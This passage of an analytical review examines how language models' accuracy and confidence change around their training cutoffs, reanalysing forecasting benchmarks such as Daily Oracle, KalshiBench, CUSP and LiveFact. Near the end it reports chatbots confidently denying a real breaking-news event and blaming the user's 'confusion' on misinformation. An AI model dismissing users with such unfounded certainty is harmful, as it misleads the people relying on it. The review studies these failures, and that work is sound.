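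Refusals also make the average decline look steeper. Dai and colleagues told the models to give definite answers, but two of the eight, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, still refused to answer roughly 10–30% of true-or-false questions, and refused more often on later ones. Each refusal counted as an error, which helps explain why Mixtral-8x7B scored 36% on the 2024 questions, where guessing would score 50%. Without these two models, the drop in average true-or-false accuracy from 2020 to 2024 shrinks from 11.9 points to 9.5. Accuracy still fell when the researchers excluded refusals. Counting refusals as errors also treats them the same as confident mistakes, even though a refusal can be a sign of low confidence.

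Later questions may also be harder. In October 2024, Dai and colleagues changed the models that write and filter the questions, so the questions for the last three of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's eight post-cutoff months came from different models.

Comparing two models on the same questions gives a rough estimate of the cutoff's effect. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.4 points between 2022 and 2023, when it passed its cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 5.0 points, even though its training data covered all of 2023. If whatever lowered Claude's accuracy affected GPT-4 equally, the cutoff accounts for about half of GPT-4's decline. On true-or-false questions, however, GPT-4 gained 0.2 points over the same period while Claude lost 3.7, so the size and even the direction of the cutoff's effect depend on the type of question.

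Öncel and colleagues tested this more directly by having six small models answer Daily Oracle questions before and after being updated with later text. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each possible answer equally, so a model can't do well by favoring the most common one. The average score rose by 0.043 on questions from after the original cutoff. It also rose by 0.027 on questions from before the cutoff, perhaps because the later text included many older pages. The score rose by 0.028 on a separate set of questions from pages published after the new text ended. The new text couldn't have included those outcomes, so much of the improvement probably came from better background knowledge rather than from learning the answers.

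### Supplying the news

If missing facts caused the whole decline, supplying them should remove it. In Daily Oracle's open-book setting, a keyword search finds the five most relevant news articles and adds up to 512 words of each to the model's input. The search covers only articles published before the day the question resolves. Some runs set an earlier cutoff for articles, such as September 2021, to imitate an outdated news archive.

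Newer articles helped Mixtral-8x7B, and its accuracy dropped noticeably after the date each archive ended. The share of questions it declined to answer fell from 14–28% to 3–15%. But Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with an archive that ended before its own cutoff than with no articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse with retrieval than without it, probably because it already knew most of the background and some of the articles were irrelevant. Accuracy declined over the five years regardless of when the archive ended. Dai and colleagues measured only accuracy, so these experiments don't show how the added news affected the models' confidence.

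In the third setting, the model receives the article that the question came from and only has to find the answer in it. Accuracy rose to around 90% for most models, but most of them still did worse on later articles. Missing facts can't explain this decline, because the article contains the answer. Dai and colleagues believe that the models' internal picture of language and the world is out of date, which makes recent articles harder for them to understand. A simpler explanation is that the later questions are harder or contain more errors. If a newer model declined just as much on the same questions, the questions would be the more likely cause.

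### Questions from forecasting sites

Other sets of questions don't show the same steady decline. Zhu and colleagues (2025) built FreshBench from 2,769 questions on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, covering January 2023 to August 2024. According to Dai and colleagues, models' accuracy on it fluctuated widely soon after the models were released. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that the same group also found that newer models are more capable but often decline faster on questions about the future.

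Dai and colleagues also tested questions that other researchers had collected from five forecasting sites. They found no clear trend in either a balanced set of 12,438 unfiltered questions or a balanced set of 3,232 filtered ones. They blame flawed questions and a changing mix of topics. In a sample of the unfiltered questions, about 70% had a flaw, such as no time limit or a subject of interest only to the person who asked. Later periods also had more sports questions.

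There were also few early questions. Before October 2022, the filtered collection had an average of 26 a month, and balancing it left fewer. If a model is right 60% of the time, the standard error of its score on 26 questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{26}} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10 percentage points. Monthly results this noisy could easily hide a decline as large as Daily Oracle's, which took five years to reach 14 points. The lack of a trend therefore isn't strong evidence against a decline. But it does mean that the steady decline in Daily Oracle comes from questions that a language model wrote from news reports, and human-written questions have yet to confirm it.

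### Results for newer models

In more recent studies, accuracy fell, rose or stayed about the same, depending on the task. Thomas and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on two large sets of dated questions, SCIDOCA and StreamingQA. In SCIDOCA, the model is given a paragraph from a scientific paper with the citations removed and has to match each gap to a paper from a list. Both models did worse on more recent papers. StreamingQA consists of closed-book questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and both models did better on more recent articles.

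Neither result isolates the effect of the cutoff. The StreamingQA articles all appeared years before the models' training ended, and the improvement may only mean that the web has more text about 2020 than about 2007. SCIDOCA covers 2012 to 2025 and gives the model the titles and abstracts it needs, so memory matters less. If recent papers cite more work, the lists are longer and the task is harder. The same study found that two of Google's Gemma 3 models were substantially better at identifying fake Reddit posts from 2019 than from 2012, although their training data ran to August 2024. Accuracy can therefore vary with the date of the material even when no cutoff falls within the period tested.

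These changes still matter to anyone choosing a model. Across 19 versions of open models and 12 datasets, Thomas and colleagues found that a model's score in one year predicted its score in the next with about one third less error than the average of all earlier years did. On one set of questions, choosing by the long-run average would have meant using the same Llama model in all 11 years they tested, but a newer Qwen model was the best in 10 of them.

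*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares nine current models on old and new puzzles that people posted online. Every model did worse on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, by between 6 and 24 points. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, fell from 76.7% to 66.7%. The cutoff may not be the cause, because the three models with stated cutoffs later than the newest puzzles lost an average of 15 points, while the six with earlier cutoffs lost 11. Grok 4.7, one of the three with later cutoffs, had the largest drop, from 56.5% to 32.0%. Some of the newest puzzles may have been missing from its training data despite the stated date, but a simpler explanation for the drop across all nine models is that the newest puzzles are harder.

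*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on current guidelines fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that most models did as well or better on questions from material published after their cutoffs. GPT-5.2 scored 51.0% on the older material and 72.6% on the newer. Some of the newer samples are tiny (GPT-5.4 has only three questions), so the gains are unreliable, but the results show no sign of a general drop. Much professional knowledge changes slowly, so a question from a recent document may have had the same answer for years.

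Accuracy can fall sharply when a task depends on whether the model has seen a specific item. *HALLMARK* (2026) asked models to identify made-up citations from memory. Four models that had done reasonably well on older papers wrongly called real citations fake far more often for computer science papers from 2024 and 2025, with error rates 35 to 62 percentage points higher. A later cutoff didn't reliably help. Qwen3-235B, with training data up to June 2025, still had an error rate close to the maximum. A model may have seen a new paper only once or twice, which is often too few times for it to remember the paper.

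### When the earlier score is too high

A drop at the cutoff can also mean that memorized answers inflated the score before it. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed how much the drop depends on the wording of the questions. They had a language model write 1,643 questions, each requiring several steps of reasoning, from theorems in mathematics and physics papers. Across eight models, accuracy was 2.2 points higher on average for papers from after the cutoff. When they asked models to fill in words removed from abstracts, accuracy was 0.7 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff, depending on the model and the set of papers.

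To see why, the researchers took 40 papers from OLMo2-7B's training data and estimated which training documents most influenced its answers to questions based on those papers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning questions. Rewriting the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, also removed the clear drop in accuracy after the cutoff, even though the solutions stayed the same. Daily Oracle's questions were also written by a language model, yet accuracy on them declines. This may be because a model can't work out which baseball player got injured the way it can work out the answer to a mathematics problem.

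Zhang and Stadie (2026) proved in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that comparing scores before and after the cutoff cannot separate fading knowledge from memorized answers. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. The model may have memorized no answers and be better at questions about times it knows well. Or memorization may have improved the earlier score by 0.05, and without it the model would have scored 0.20 in both periods. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

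Zhang and Stadie also showed that scores can keep getting worse well after the cutoff. They gave five leading models questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and compared each forecast with the crowd's. Relative to the crowd, four of the five did significantly worse on the later half of their questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale. These differences nearly disappeared when all five models were tested on the same short period, from March to July 2026. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the models' knowledge was going stale over the longer periods. Comparing forecasts with the crowd's removes some differences in difficulty, but a change in the mix of questions could still contribute to the decline.

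A sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff suggests that a model had memorized answers to older problems, since gaps in background knowledge should lower accuracy gradually. Zhang and Stadie looked for such a drop on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench by comparing two older models with models trained later. Relative to the later models, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its own. Neither model had a significant drop at the other dates they tested. This is good evidence that accuracy falls at the cutoff itself, but the fall mostly reflects the loss of memorized answers, so the models may have been no worse at programming.

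Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on Daily Oracle's true-or-false questions fell from 74% in 2023 to 64% in 2024. Accuracy alone, however precisely measured, doesn't show whether the model's confidence fell too. Finding out would require recording the probability the model gave each answer.

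## Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that some facts last much longer than others. Alaska will almost certainly have the same capital in twenty years, but nobody knows who its governor will be. As its training data ages, a model should therefore stay confident about the capital and become less confident about the governor. They called the failure to do this "poor temporal calibration".

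Dhingra and colleagues trained versions of T5, a Google language model, on news from 2010 to 2018 and had them complete statements such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" for different years. On facts that change over time, a version trained without dates scored 28.1 out of 100 for its training years and 19.8 for 2019 and 2020. A version that also saw each article's year scored 29.6 and 22.2. The researchers then wrote statements whose answers change often, rarely or never. As the dates got later, the models spread their probability over more possible answers, and the spread grew fastest for facts that change often. Confidence fell, as it should, but this evidence was qualitative and doesn't show whether it fell by the right amount.

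A year later, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied whether models can judge their own knowledge, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. According to Nel, they found that larger models were better calibrated on factual questions. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites the same work, among others, for the finding that post-training makes a model's token probabilities much less well calibrated. Neither result shows what happens to confidence on questions about events after training.

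### KalshiBench

Nel's test, KalshiBench, measures calibration on outcomes that a model can't have memorized. Its 300 Kalshi questions all resolved in the 46 days after October 1, 2025, the latest cutoff Nel lists for any of the five models. Sports, politics and entertainment account for 185 of the questions. Each model received a question with the market's rules, wrote out its reasoning, answered "yes" or "no", and gave a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". Each model was also told in the prompt to be calibrated, so that it would be correct about 70% of the time when it was 70% confident.

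The five models' accuracy ranged only from 64% to 69%, but their ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, a version of OpenAI's model set to reason at length. Claude was the only model to beat a constant forecast of the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.241. GPT-5.2-XHigh scored 0.433, far worse than answering 50% to everything. Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident and that extended reasoning made them more so.

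### Confidence in "yes" or confidence in the answer?

A check that isn't in the paper but uses only its published tables casts doubt on the highest of these figures. GPT-5.2-XHigh answered "yes" to 69 questions, but the number it gave for "yes" was below 50% only once. So on at least 230 questions, it answered "no" while apparently giving "yes" a probability of 50% or more.

The model probably reported confidence in its own answer, since it seems unlikely to have contradicted itself so often. "No" followed by "96" would then mean it was 96% sure of "no". The prompt may have encouraged this by describing confidence in terms of how often the model is correct. But the scoring treats the same number as a 96% chance of "yes". If the event doesn't happen, the model gets a Brier score of 0.92 for a forecast that should have scored 0.0016.

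The paper's figures for high confidence suggest the same mix-up. One table gives GPT-5.2-XHigh an accuracy of 33.7% on the 104 questions where its number was at least 90. Another shows that only 27.7% of its answers above 90% confidence were wrong, so about 72% were right. Both figures would make sense if the first is the share of those questions that resolved "yes". The totals support this explanation, because multiplying each bin's "accuracy" by its number of questions and adding the results gives 121, which is exactly the number of questions that resolved "yes", while the model answered 196 correctly.

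The table below makes the same comparison for every model. The last three columns concern the model's confidence in its own answer, whether "yes" or "no".

| Model | Accuracy | Published ECE | "Yes" answers | Numbers of 50 or more for "yes" | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Wrong when above 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 109 | 123 | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 20.8% |
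| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 81 | 222 | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 72 | 180 | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.395 | 69 | 299 | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 96 | 257 | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 14.7% |

Only Claude's answers and numbers look consistent with each other. Its two counts differ by 14, which could easily come from borderline cases. The counts differ by 161 for DeepSeek, 141 for Kimi and 108 for Qwen3. These three also gave some numbers well below 50, so they seem to have switched between the two readings from one question to the next.

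The published tables also allow a rough correction of GPT-5.2-XHigh's scores. If its numbers were confidence in its own answers, the error rates Nel reports above 70%, 80% and 90% confidence imply an ECE of about 0.15 and a Brier score of about 0.25. The model would still do slightly worse than the base rate, but most of its gap with Claude would disappear.

### The overconfidence that remains

The models were still overconfident after this correction. Nel doesn't define "average confidence", but using the larger of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" reproduces the published averages to within about 0.2 points. The mix-up doesn't affect this measure, because a model that is 96% sure of "no" counts as 96% confident whether it writes 96 or 4. By this measure, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.5 to 16 points.

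In Nel's results, between 15% and 32% of answers given with over 90% confidence were wrong, when fewer than 10% should have been. These figures must include confident "no" answers, although Nel's written formula counts only answers with a high probability of "yes". Claude gave "yes" a probability of 90% or more on just 20 questions, and no number of errors out of 20 or fewer questions gives its published error rate of 20.8%.

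With 300 questions, the standard error of each model's accuracy is nearly 3 points, so Claude's 4.5-point gap could be due to chance. The other four gaps are too large to be due to chance. Distance from the cutoff doesn't explain the differences between models, since Claude had the earliest listed cutoff, April 2025, and the smallest gap.

The models were also only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Nel reports average confidence on wrong answers, and combining this with the overall average gives the figure for right answers. Qwen3 was about 82% confident when right and 80% when wrong. DeepSeek had the largest gap, at about 76% and 69%. Lowering all of a model's confidence scores by the same amount would reduce its overconfidence but wouldn't widen this gap.

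Claude's results by topic show why accuracy and confidence need separate measures. It got only 4 of 11 cryptocurrency questions right, but its Brier score on them was 0.240, so its forecasts must have stayed fairly close to 50%. On 19 questions about what public figures would mention, it got 10 right and scored 0.357. It was more accurate on the second group but far too confident. Both groups are too small to show which topics Claude forecasts well.

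### Using the crowd's confidence as the standard

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, tested 13 older and smaller open models, from GPT-2 (cutoff December 2017) to OLMo-2 (cutoff December 2023). Their benchmark has 2,256 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model seems to have answered only questions from after its own cutoff, since GPT-2 answered 401 yes-or-no questions and OLMo-2 answered 145. Most of the models couldn't reliably state a probability, so the researchers calculated confidence from token probabilities.

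On yes-or-no questions, models with similar accuracy often had different confidence scores (lower is better). GPT-2 XL was right 67% of the time and scored 0.45, while OLMo-7B-Instruct was right 65% of the time and scored 0.38. LLaMA-7B, which is newer than GPT-2 XL, did worse on both measures, with 57% accuracy and a score of 0.52.

Yuan and colleagues call this a modified Brier score, and the modification matters. Instead of comparing confidence with the outcome, it compares it with a target based on the final forecast of Metaculus users. If those users gave the correct outcome a probability *P*, the target is

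$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log_2(2P)}}$$

The target is 0.5 when the crowd is evenly split, but only 0.73 when the crowd is certain. The score therefore penalizes a model that is 100% sure of the right answer, even when every Metaculus user agrees with it. A low score means the model's confidence is close to this target, not that the model is well calibrated.

The score also depends heavily on how the researchers extract confidence. For each question, they took ten outputs from LLaMA-7B and tried five ways of combining them. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%, while the score ranged from 0.29 to 0.62. Most of the other models' scores fall within that range, so a difference between two models' scores may be due more to the method than to the models.

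The benchmark also asks for dates and quantities. Almost every model's date predictions had close to the maximum error, though the newest models had only four date questions. On quantities, GPT-2 XL made smaller percentage errors than OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, but its probability distribution was further from the target. Yuan and colleagues found no clear decline in performance as questions moved further from the cutoff, but these models were often barely better than guessing, so their performance had little room to decline.

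### Does reasoning make models overconfident?

Nel's case against extended reasoning relied mostly on GPT-5.2-XHigh, which used about nine times as many tokens as Claude and had the highest ECE. The corrected figures weaken that case but don't eliminate it. The three models that Nel lists as using extended or enhanced reasoning were overconfident by 12 to 16 points, and the other two by 5 and 9. But the five models each come from a different developer and differ in much more than how long they reason. A fair test would compare a single model with reasoning on and off.

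*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using statements from three reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training ended before the last two reports came out, while some other models could have trained on all three. The study doesn't separate these cases, so its results don't show how reasoning affects confidence on post-cutoff questions.

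Other evidence suggests that reasoning through a question first can help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on Metaculus questions and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved Brier scores on post-cutoff questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that the advantage of asking for confidence after the answer was largest in mathematics and smaller for factual recall. Working through a problem may help a model detect a failed solution, but it can't supply a missing fact.

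The most varied comparison comes from CUSP, the benchmark of scientific advances in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Its multiple-choice questions describe a scientific problem and ask which of four technical approaches will solve it by a certain date. Training models to reason at length made little visible difference to their calibration on these questions. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20B, which had that training, had ECEs of 0.32 and 0.37, while GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which did not, had ECEs of 0.35 and 0.39.

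Average confidence on these questions was also a poor guide to which model was more accurate. GPT-4o was 88% confident and right 53% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.4 was 85% confident and right 82% of the time. GPT-5.4 was less well calibrated on CUSP's yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, where it was 70% confident and right only half the time. All six models were overconfident on those questions.

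Some models are instead underconfident. GPT-5, for example, often disclaimed knowledge of economic facts that it then got right. It is less clear whether models also hedge too much on events after their cutoffs. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and suggested that the four Claude models converged on the same hedged forecasts for these later events. Their evidence is that the average correlation between the models' errors rose from 0.53 to 0.75. But models that lack the same information tend to make the same mistakes, whether they hedge or not. The study doesn't report the models' average confidence, which would be a more direct test.

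### Comparing the two sides of the cutoff

A benchmark made up only of post-cutoff questions can't show that the cutoff caused the overconfidence. A model that is 15 points overconfident about November's elections may have been just as overconfident about elections it read about in training. The comparison that would settle the matter uses the same model and equally difficult questions from both sides of its cutoff, and records confidence in the same way each time. The researcher can then calculate how much overconfidence changed:

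$$D = (c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{after}}) - (c_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{before}})$$

where *c* is average confidence and *a* is accuracy. If *D* is zero, confidence fell by as much as accuracy did. If it is positive, confidence fell too little. Such a test needs many questions. With accuracy around 65%, a change of 5 points would stand out from chance only with roughly 700 questions on each side.

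Refusal rates give a crude way to compare confidence with accuracy. Pęzik and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B declined 5.9% of dated news questions about events before its knowledge dropped off and 32% of those about later events. It became more cautious, but it still tried to answer most questions about events it probably knew nothing about.

CUSP comes closer to the full design. Its 500-event comparison gives accuracy and overconfidence on both sides of the cutoff for three models, and adding the two gives average confidence. These are the multiple-choice results without web search:

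| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Average confidence, before → after | Overconfidence, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% → 82% | 85% → 82% | 0.3 → −0.5 points | 0.040 → 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% → 72% | 72% → 71% | −5.1 → −0.8 points | 0.074 → 0.040 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67% → 57% | 92% → 90% | 24.6 → 33.2 points | 0.252 → 0.332 |

The three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4's confidence fell along with its accuracy, so it stayed well calibrated. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell by 10 points but its confidence fell by only about 1, so it became more overconfident. Its overconfidence after the cutoff was 33 points, about three quarters of which had been there before. A test that used only the later questions would have made all 33 points look like an effect of the cutoff.

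Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better calibrated after the cutoff only because it had been underconfident before. Its accuracy fell closer to its confidence, which barely changed. A lower ECE after the cutoff therefore doesn't prove that a model's confidence falls with its accuracy. If Claude's accuracy had fallen another 10 points and its confidence had stayed the same, it would have been overconfident.

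These differences are uncertain. At most 119 of the questions put to DeepSeek R1 date from before its cutoff, so its 10-point fall in accuracy is only about two standard errors. The smaller changes for the other two models could easily be chance. The researchers also didn't match the earlier and later advances for difficulty, so the later ones may have been harder or easier to predict.

CUSP's yes-or-no questions help less because the correct answer is always "yes" in one set, which asks about advances that happened, and always "no" in the other, which asks about altered versions of them. A model that tends to say "yes" will look good on the first set and bad on the second. After the cutoff, GPT-5.4's ECE rose from 0.109 to 0.152 on the first set but fell from 0.338 to 0.211 on the second.

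### Matching the difficulty of the questions

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* accounts for question difficulty much better. Its 201 earlier questions resolved before any of the nine models' cutoffs, and its 276 later ones resolved after all of them. Metaculus users found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243 for forecasts made in the first two weeks of each question. The models' average Brier score rose from 0.11 on the earlier questions to 0.24 on the later ones.

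The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose listed cutoff was September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, their scores were much closer, at 0.23 and 0.21, so the cutoff itself probably caused most of the loss.

But the study reports neither average confidence nor ECE, and the Brier score alone can't show whether confidence fell enough. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident scores 0.24, and so does an overconfident model that is right 65% of the time and always 76% confident.

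One pair of examples suggests that confidence does fall. Even though it was told to use only knowledge from before 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023. It gave a 67% chance that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, in June 2025, and none did. Averaging such forecasts over all 477 questions would show whether confidence fell enough to match the drop in accuracy.

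*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* does report calibration both before and after the training cutoff. Like Dimitriadis and colleagues, it splits the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration (called reliability), a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones (resolution) and a part that depends only on the base rate. For Claude Opus (the paper doesn't specify which version), reliability went from 0.023 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.012 on those that resolved from June 30, 2025. Taking square roots, the typical gap between its forecast probabilities and how often the events happened was about 15 percentage points before and 11 after. Its calibration therefore seems to have been no worse and may have improved, although the error ranges overlap. Resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, meaning Opus became worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

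This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because accuracy hardly fell. All six models had better Brier scores on the later questions. Those questions were probably just easier, since scores improved even for two Qwen models whose cutoff, according to the paper, came before both periods. The Claude models did little better than the base rate on the earlier questions, which suggests that they remembered few of the outcomes.

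Another problem is that the dividing date comes before the listed cutoffs of three of the four Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 40% of the questions in the "after" group resolved before the model's cutoff of January 2026. The two Opus models are affected much less, so the reliability figures may still be sound.

A model may not remember the answer to a question from before its cutoff. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) checks this by asking models to recall how each earlier market resolved. A wrong outcome scores zero, and if the outcome is right, an AI grader uses web search to check the model's evidence. Recording confidence as well would let researchers compare three groups of questions: those whose outcomes the model remembers, those whose outcomes it could have learned but didn't, and those that resolved after its training. If the last two groups show equally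 high confidence and equally low accuracy, the model generally fails to recognize when it lacks knowledge, and the cutoff only makes this happen on more questions.

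## What do models say about sudden events missing from their training?

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several AI chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from a research center at Columbia University's journalism school, quotes ChatGPT's answer: "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, called the question's premise unsupported and suggested that such claims came from misinformation. It added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which was true but described a time before the attack.

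Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the same mistake. He also quotes ChatGPT, which attributed the user's "confusion" partly to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

*Wired* described the wrong answers as expected behavior for models with a training cutoff, which was September 2024 for this version of ChatGPT. CJR instead calls them a product defect. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the earlier failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

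When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from *Wired*, the problem seemed to be gone. He suspects that OpenAI had patched it, but the change could also have come from the news reports that kept appearing, or from chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different tries. All of this evidence is anecdotal, and a few attempts at one question aren't enough to tell what changed.

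Even without a search, ChatGPT could have answered that it had no record of an attack and that its training data ended in 2024. A missing search would therefore explain its lack of information about the raid, but not its denial.

### When absence from memory is evidence

A user's question may imply that a major event has happened, such as the capture of a president, when the model has no information about it. If the event would have fallen well within the period covered by the training data, the lack of information is strong evidence that it didn't happen, because thousands of pages would have mentioned it. If the event would have fallen after the cutoff, the model would have no information about it whether or not it happened, so the lack of information doesn't justify a flat denial.

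Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difference precise. Let *E* be the event, *R* the user's report of it and *A* the absence of any memory of it. If the report and the absence are independent once we know whether the event happened, then

$$\frac{P(E \mid R, A)}{P(\text{not } E \mid R, A)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(R \mid \text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(A \mid \text{not } E)}$$

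If the event had a 1% chance beforehand, and a user is 50 times likelier to report it if it happened than if it didn't, the first two factors give odds of 1/99 × 50 ≈ 0.51, or a probability of about 34%. After the cutoff, the last factor is 1, which leaves the probability at 34%. Before the cutoff, the last factor is 0.02 for a model that remembers 98% of such events, which brings the probability back to about 1%. "That didn't happen" is therefore a reasonable answer about an event dated before the cutoff, but not about one dated after it.

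The result depends on the assumed numbers. People repeat hoaxes and test chatbots with false premises, so a report might be only five times as likely if the event happened as if it didn't. The event would then have a probability of about 5%, and "probably not" would be a fair answer. But the starting probability should grow with the time since the cutoff. An event with a 1% chance in any three-month period has about a 5% chance over the 15 months between ChatGPT's cutoff and the raid. From that starting point, a report that is 50 times as likely if the event happened raises the probability to about 72%.

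### Knowing today's date

A model can apply this reasoning only if it knows today's date and its own cutoff. Without a date in its instructions, it has to guess, and van Adrichem and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions place the present within a year of the end of their training data. Two OLMo2 models with data up to December 2023 named 2023 as the current year for every prompt. The smaller model gave that year an average probability of 60%, and the larger one 53%. Before this tuning, their answers varied and had probabilities of about 5%.

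A model that assumes no time has passed since its training will treat almost every event as one it should remember. Partial doubt about the date isn't enough to correct this. If *q* is the probability the model gives to its training data covering the event's date, the last factor in the formula becomes 0.02*q* + (1 − *q*). With the same 1% starting point and a report 50 times likelier if the event happened, the results are:

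| Probability that the training data covers the date | Probability that the event happened |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 34% |

Mistakes about the cutoff have a similar effect. A model that places its cutoff too late treats having no memory of an event as evidence that it didn't happen, even when the event came after the training data ended. If it places the cutoff too early, it ignores missing memories that are useful evidence. Both mistakes seem possible. Some models give a cutoff date that is much too early, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* found that others go on claiming knowledge after their accuracy has fallen to chance.

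The stated cutoff is also too late a dividing line, because a model's knowledge becomes sparse before that date. If a model can recall just half of the major events from the last few months of its training data, failing to recall an event only halves the odds that it happened. In the example, the probability would fall from 34% to 20%.

### Declining to judge

In tests, some models readily decline to answer questions about recent events. On the dated news questions that Pęzik and colleagues collected, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions from after the last drop in their knowledge, and Gemma 3 27B declined 46%. But the prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Many of the questions also ask for a name or a date, which a model can't supply without information about the event. If a question presupposes an event, though, a model can answer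 by denying that the event happened.

Fact-checking tests come closer to this situation. *RealFactBench* (2025) compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025 onwards and found that models trained on earlier data did much worse on the later claims. But a fall in overall performance can come from rejecting true claims or from accepting false ones, and these errors need opposite corrections.

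*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models withhold judgment when the evidence is insufficient. The researchers collected 737 events from world news in November 2025 and had a language model write 4,392 claims about them, which people then checked. Models had to label each claim "real", "fake" or "ambiguous" under three conditions, with evidence that stopped three days before the event's headline date, on that date, or three days after it.

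In one of the two scoring methods, the correct label depends on the evidence available. When the evidence stops three days before the event, the correct label is "ambiguous" for 3,698 claims, including most of those that later proved true or false, and only 694 claims can be settled. With evidence up to three days after the event, 1,489 claims are ambiguous.

The published accuracy figures also give a range for how often each model failed to answer "ambiguous" when it should have. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, labeled about 1,041 claims correctly with the earliest evidence. Even if all of those were ambiguous, it mislabeled at least 72% of the 3,698 ambiguous claims. The last column below gives this range for seven of the models.

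| Model | Accuracy, evidence to 3 days before | Accuracy, evidence to 3 days after | Ambiguous claims mislabeled with the earliest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 72% | 2–20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 77% | 4–23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 50% | 7–25% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 74% | 11–30% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 81% | 19–37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 65% | 55–74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 69% | 72–91% |

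Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B were almost equally accurate once evidence was available, but before the event Llama labeled most ambiguous claims real or fake. GPT-5.1 was more accurate than GPT-5.2 after the event and less cautious before it. How well a model judges evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it notices that evidence is missing.

However, a model can have high accuracy before the event without good judgment. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would be right 84% of the time with the earliest evidence, more often than any of the 18 models. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's 79% may come from a general preference for that label, since it was right on only half the claims when it had later evidence. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it gives the three labels equal weight. With the earliest evidence, GPT-5.2 had the highest macro-F1, 64 out of 100, while always answering "ambiguous"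 would score about 30.

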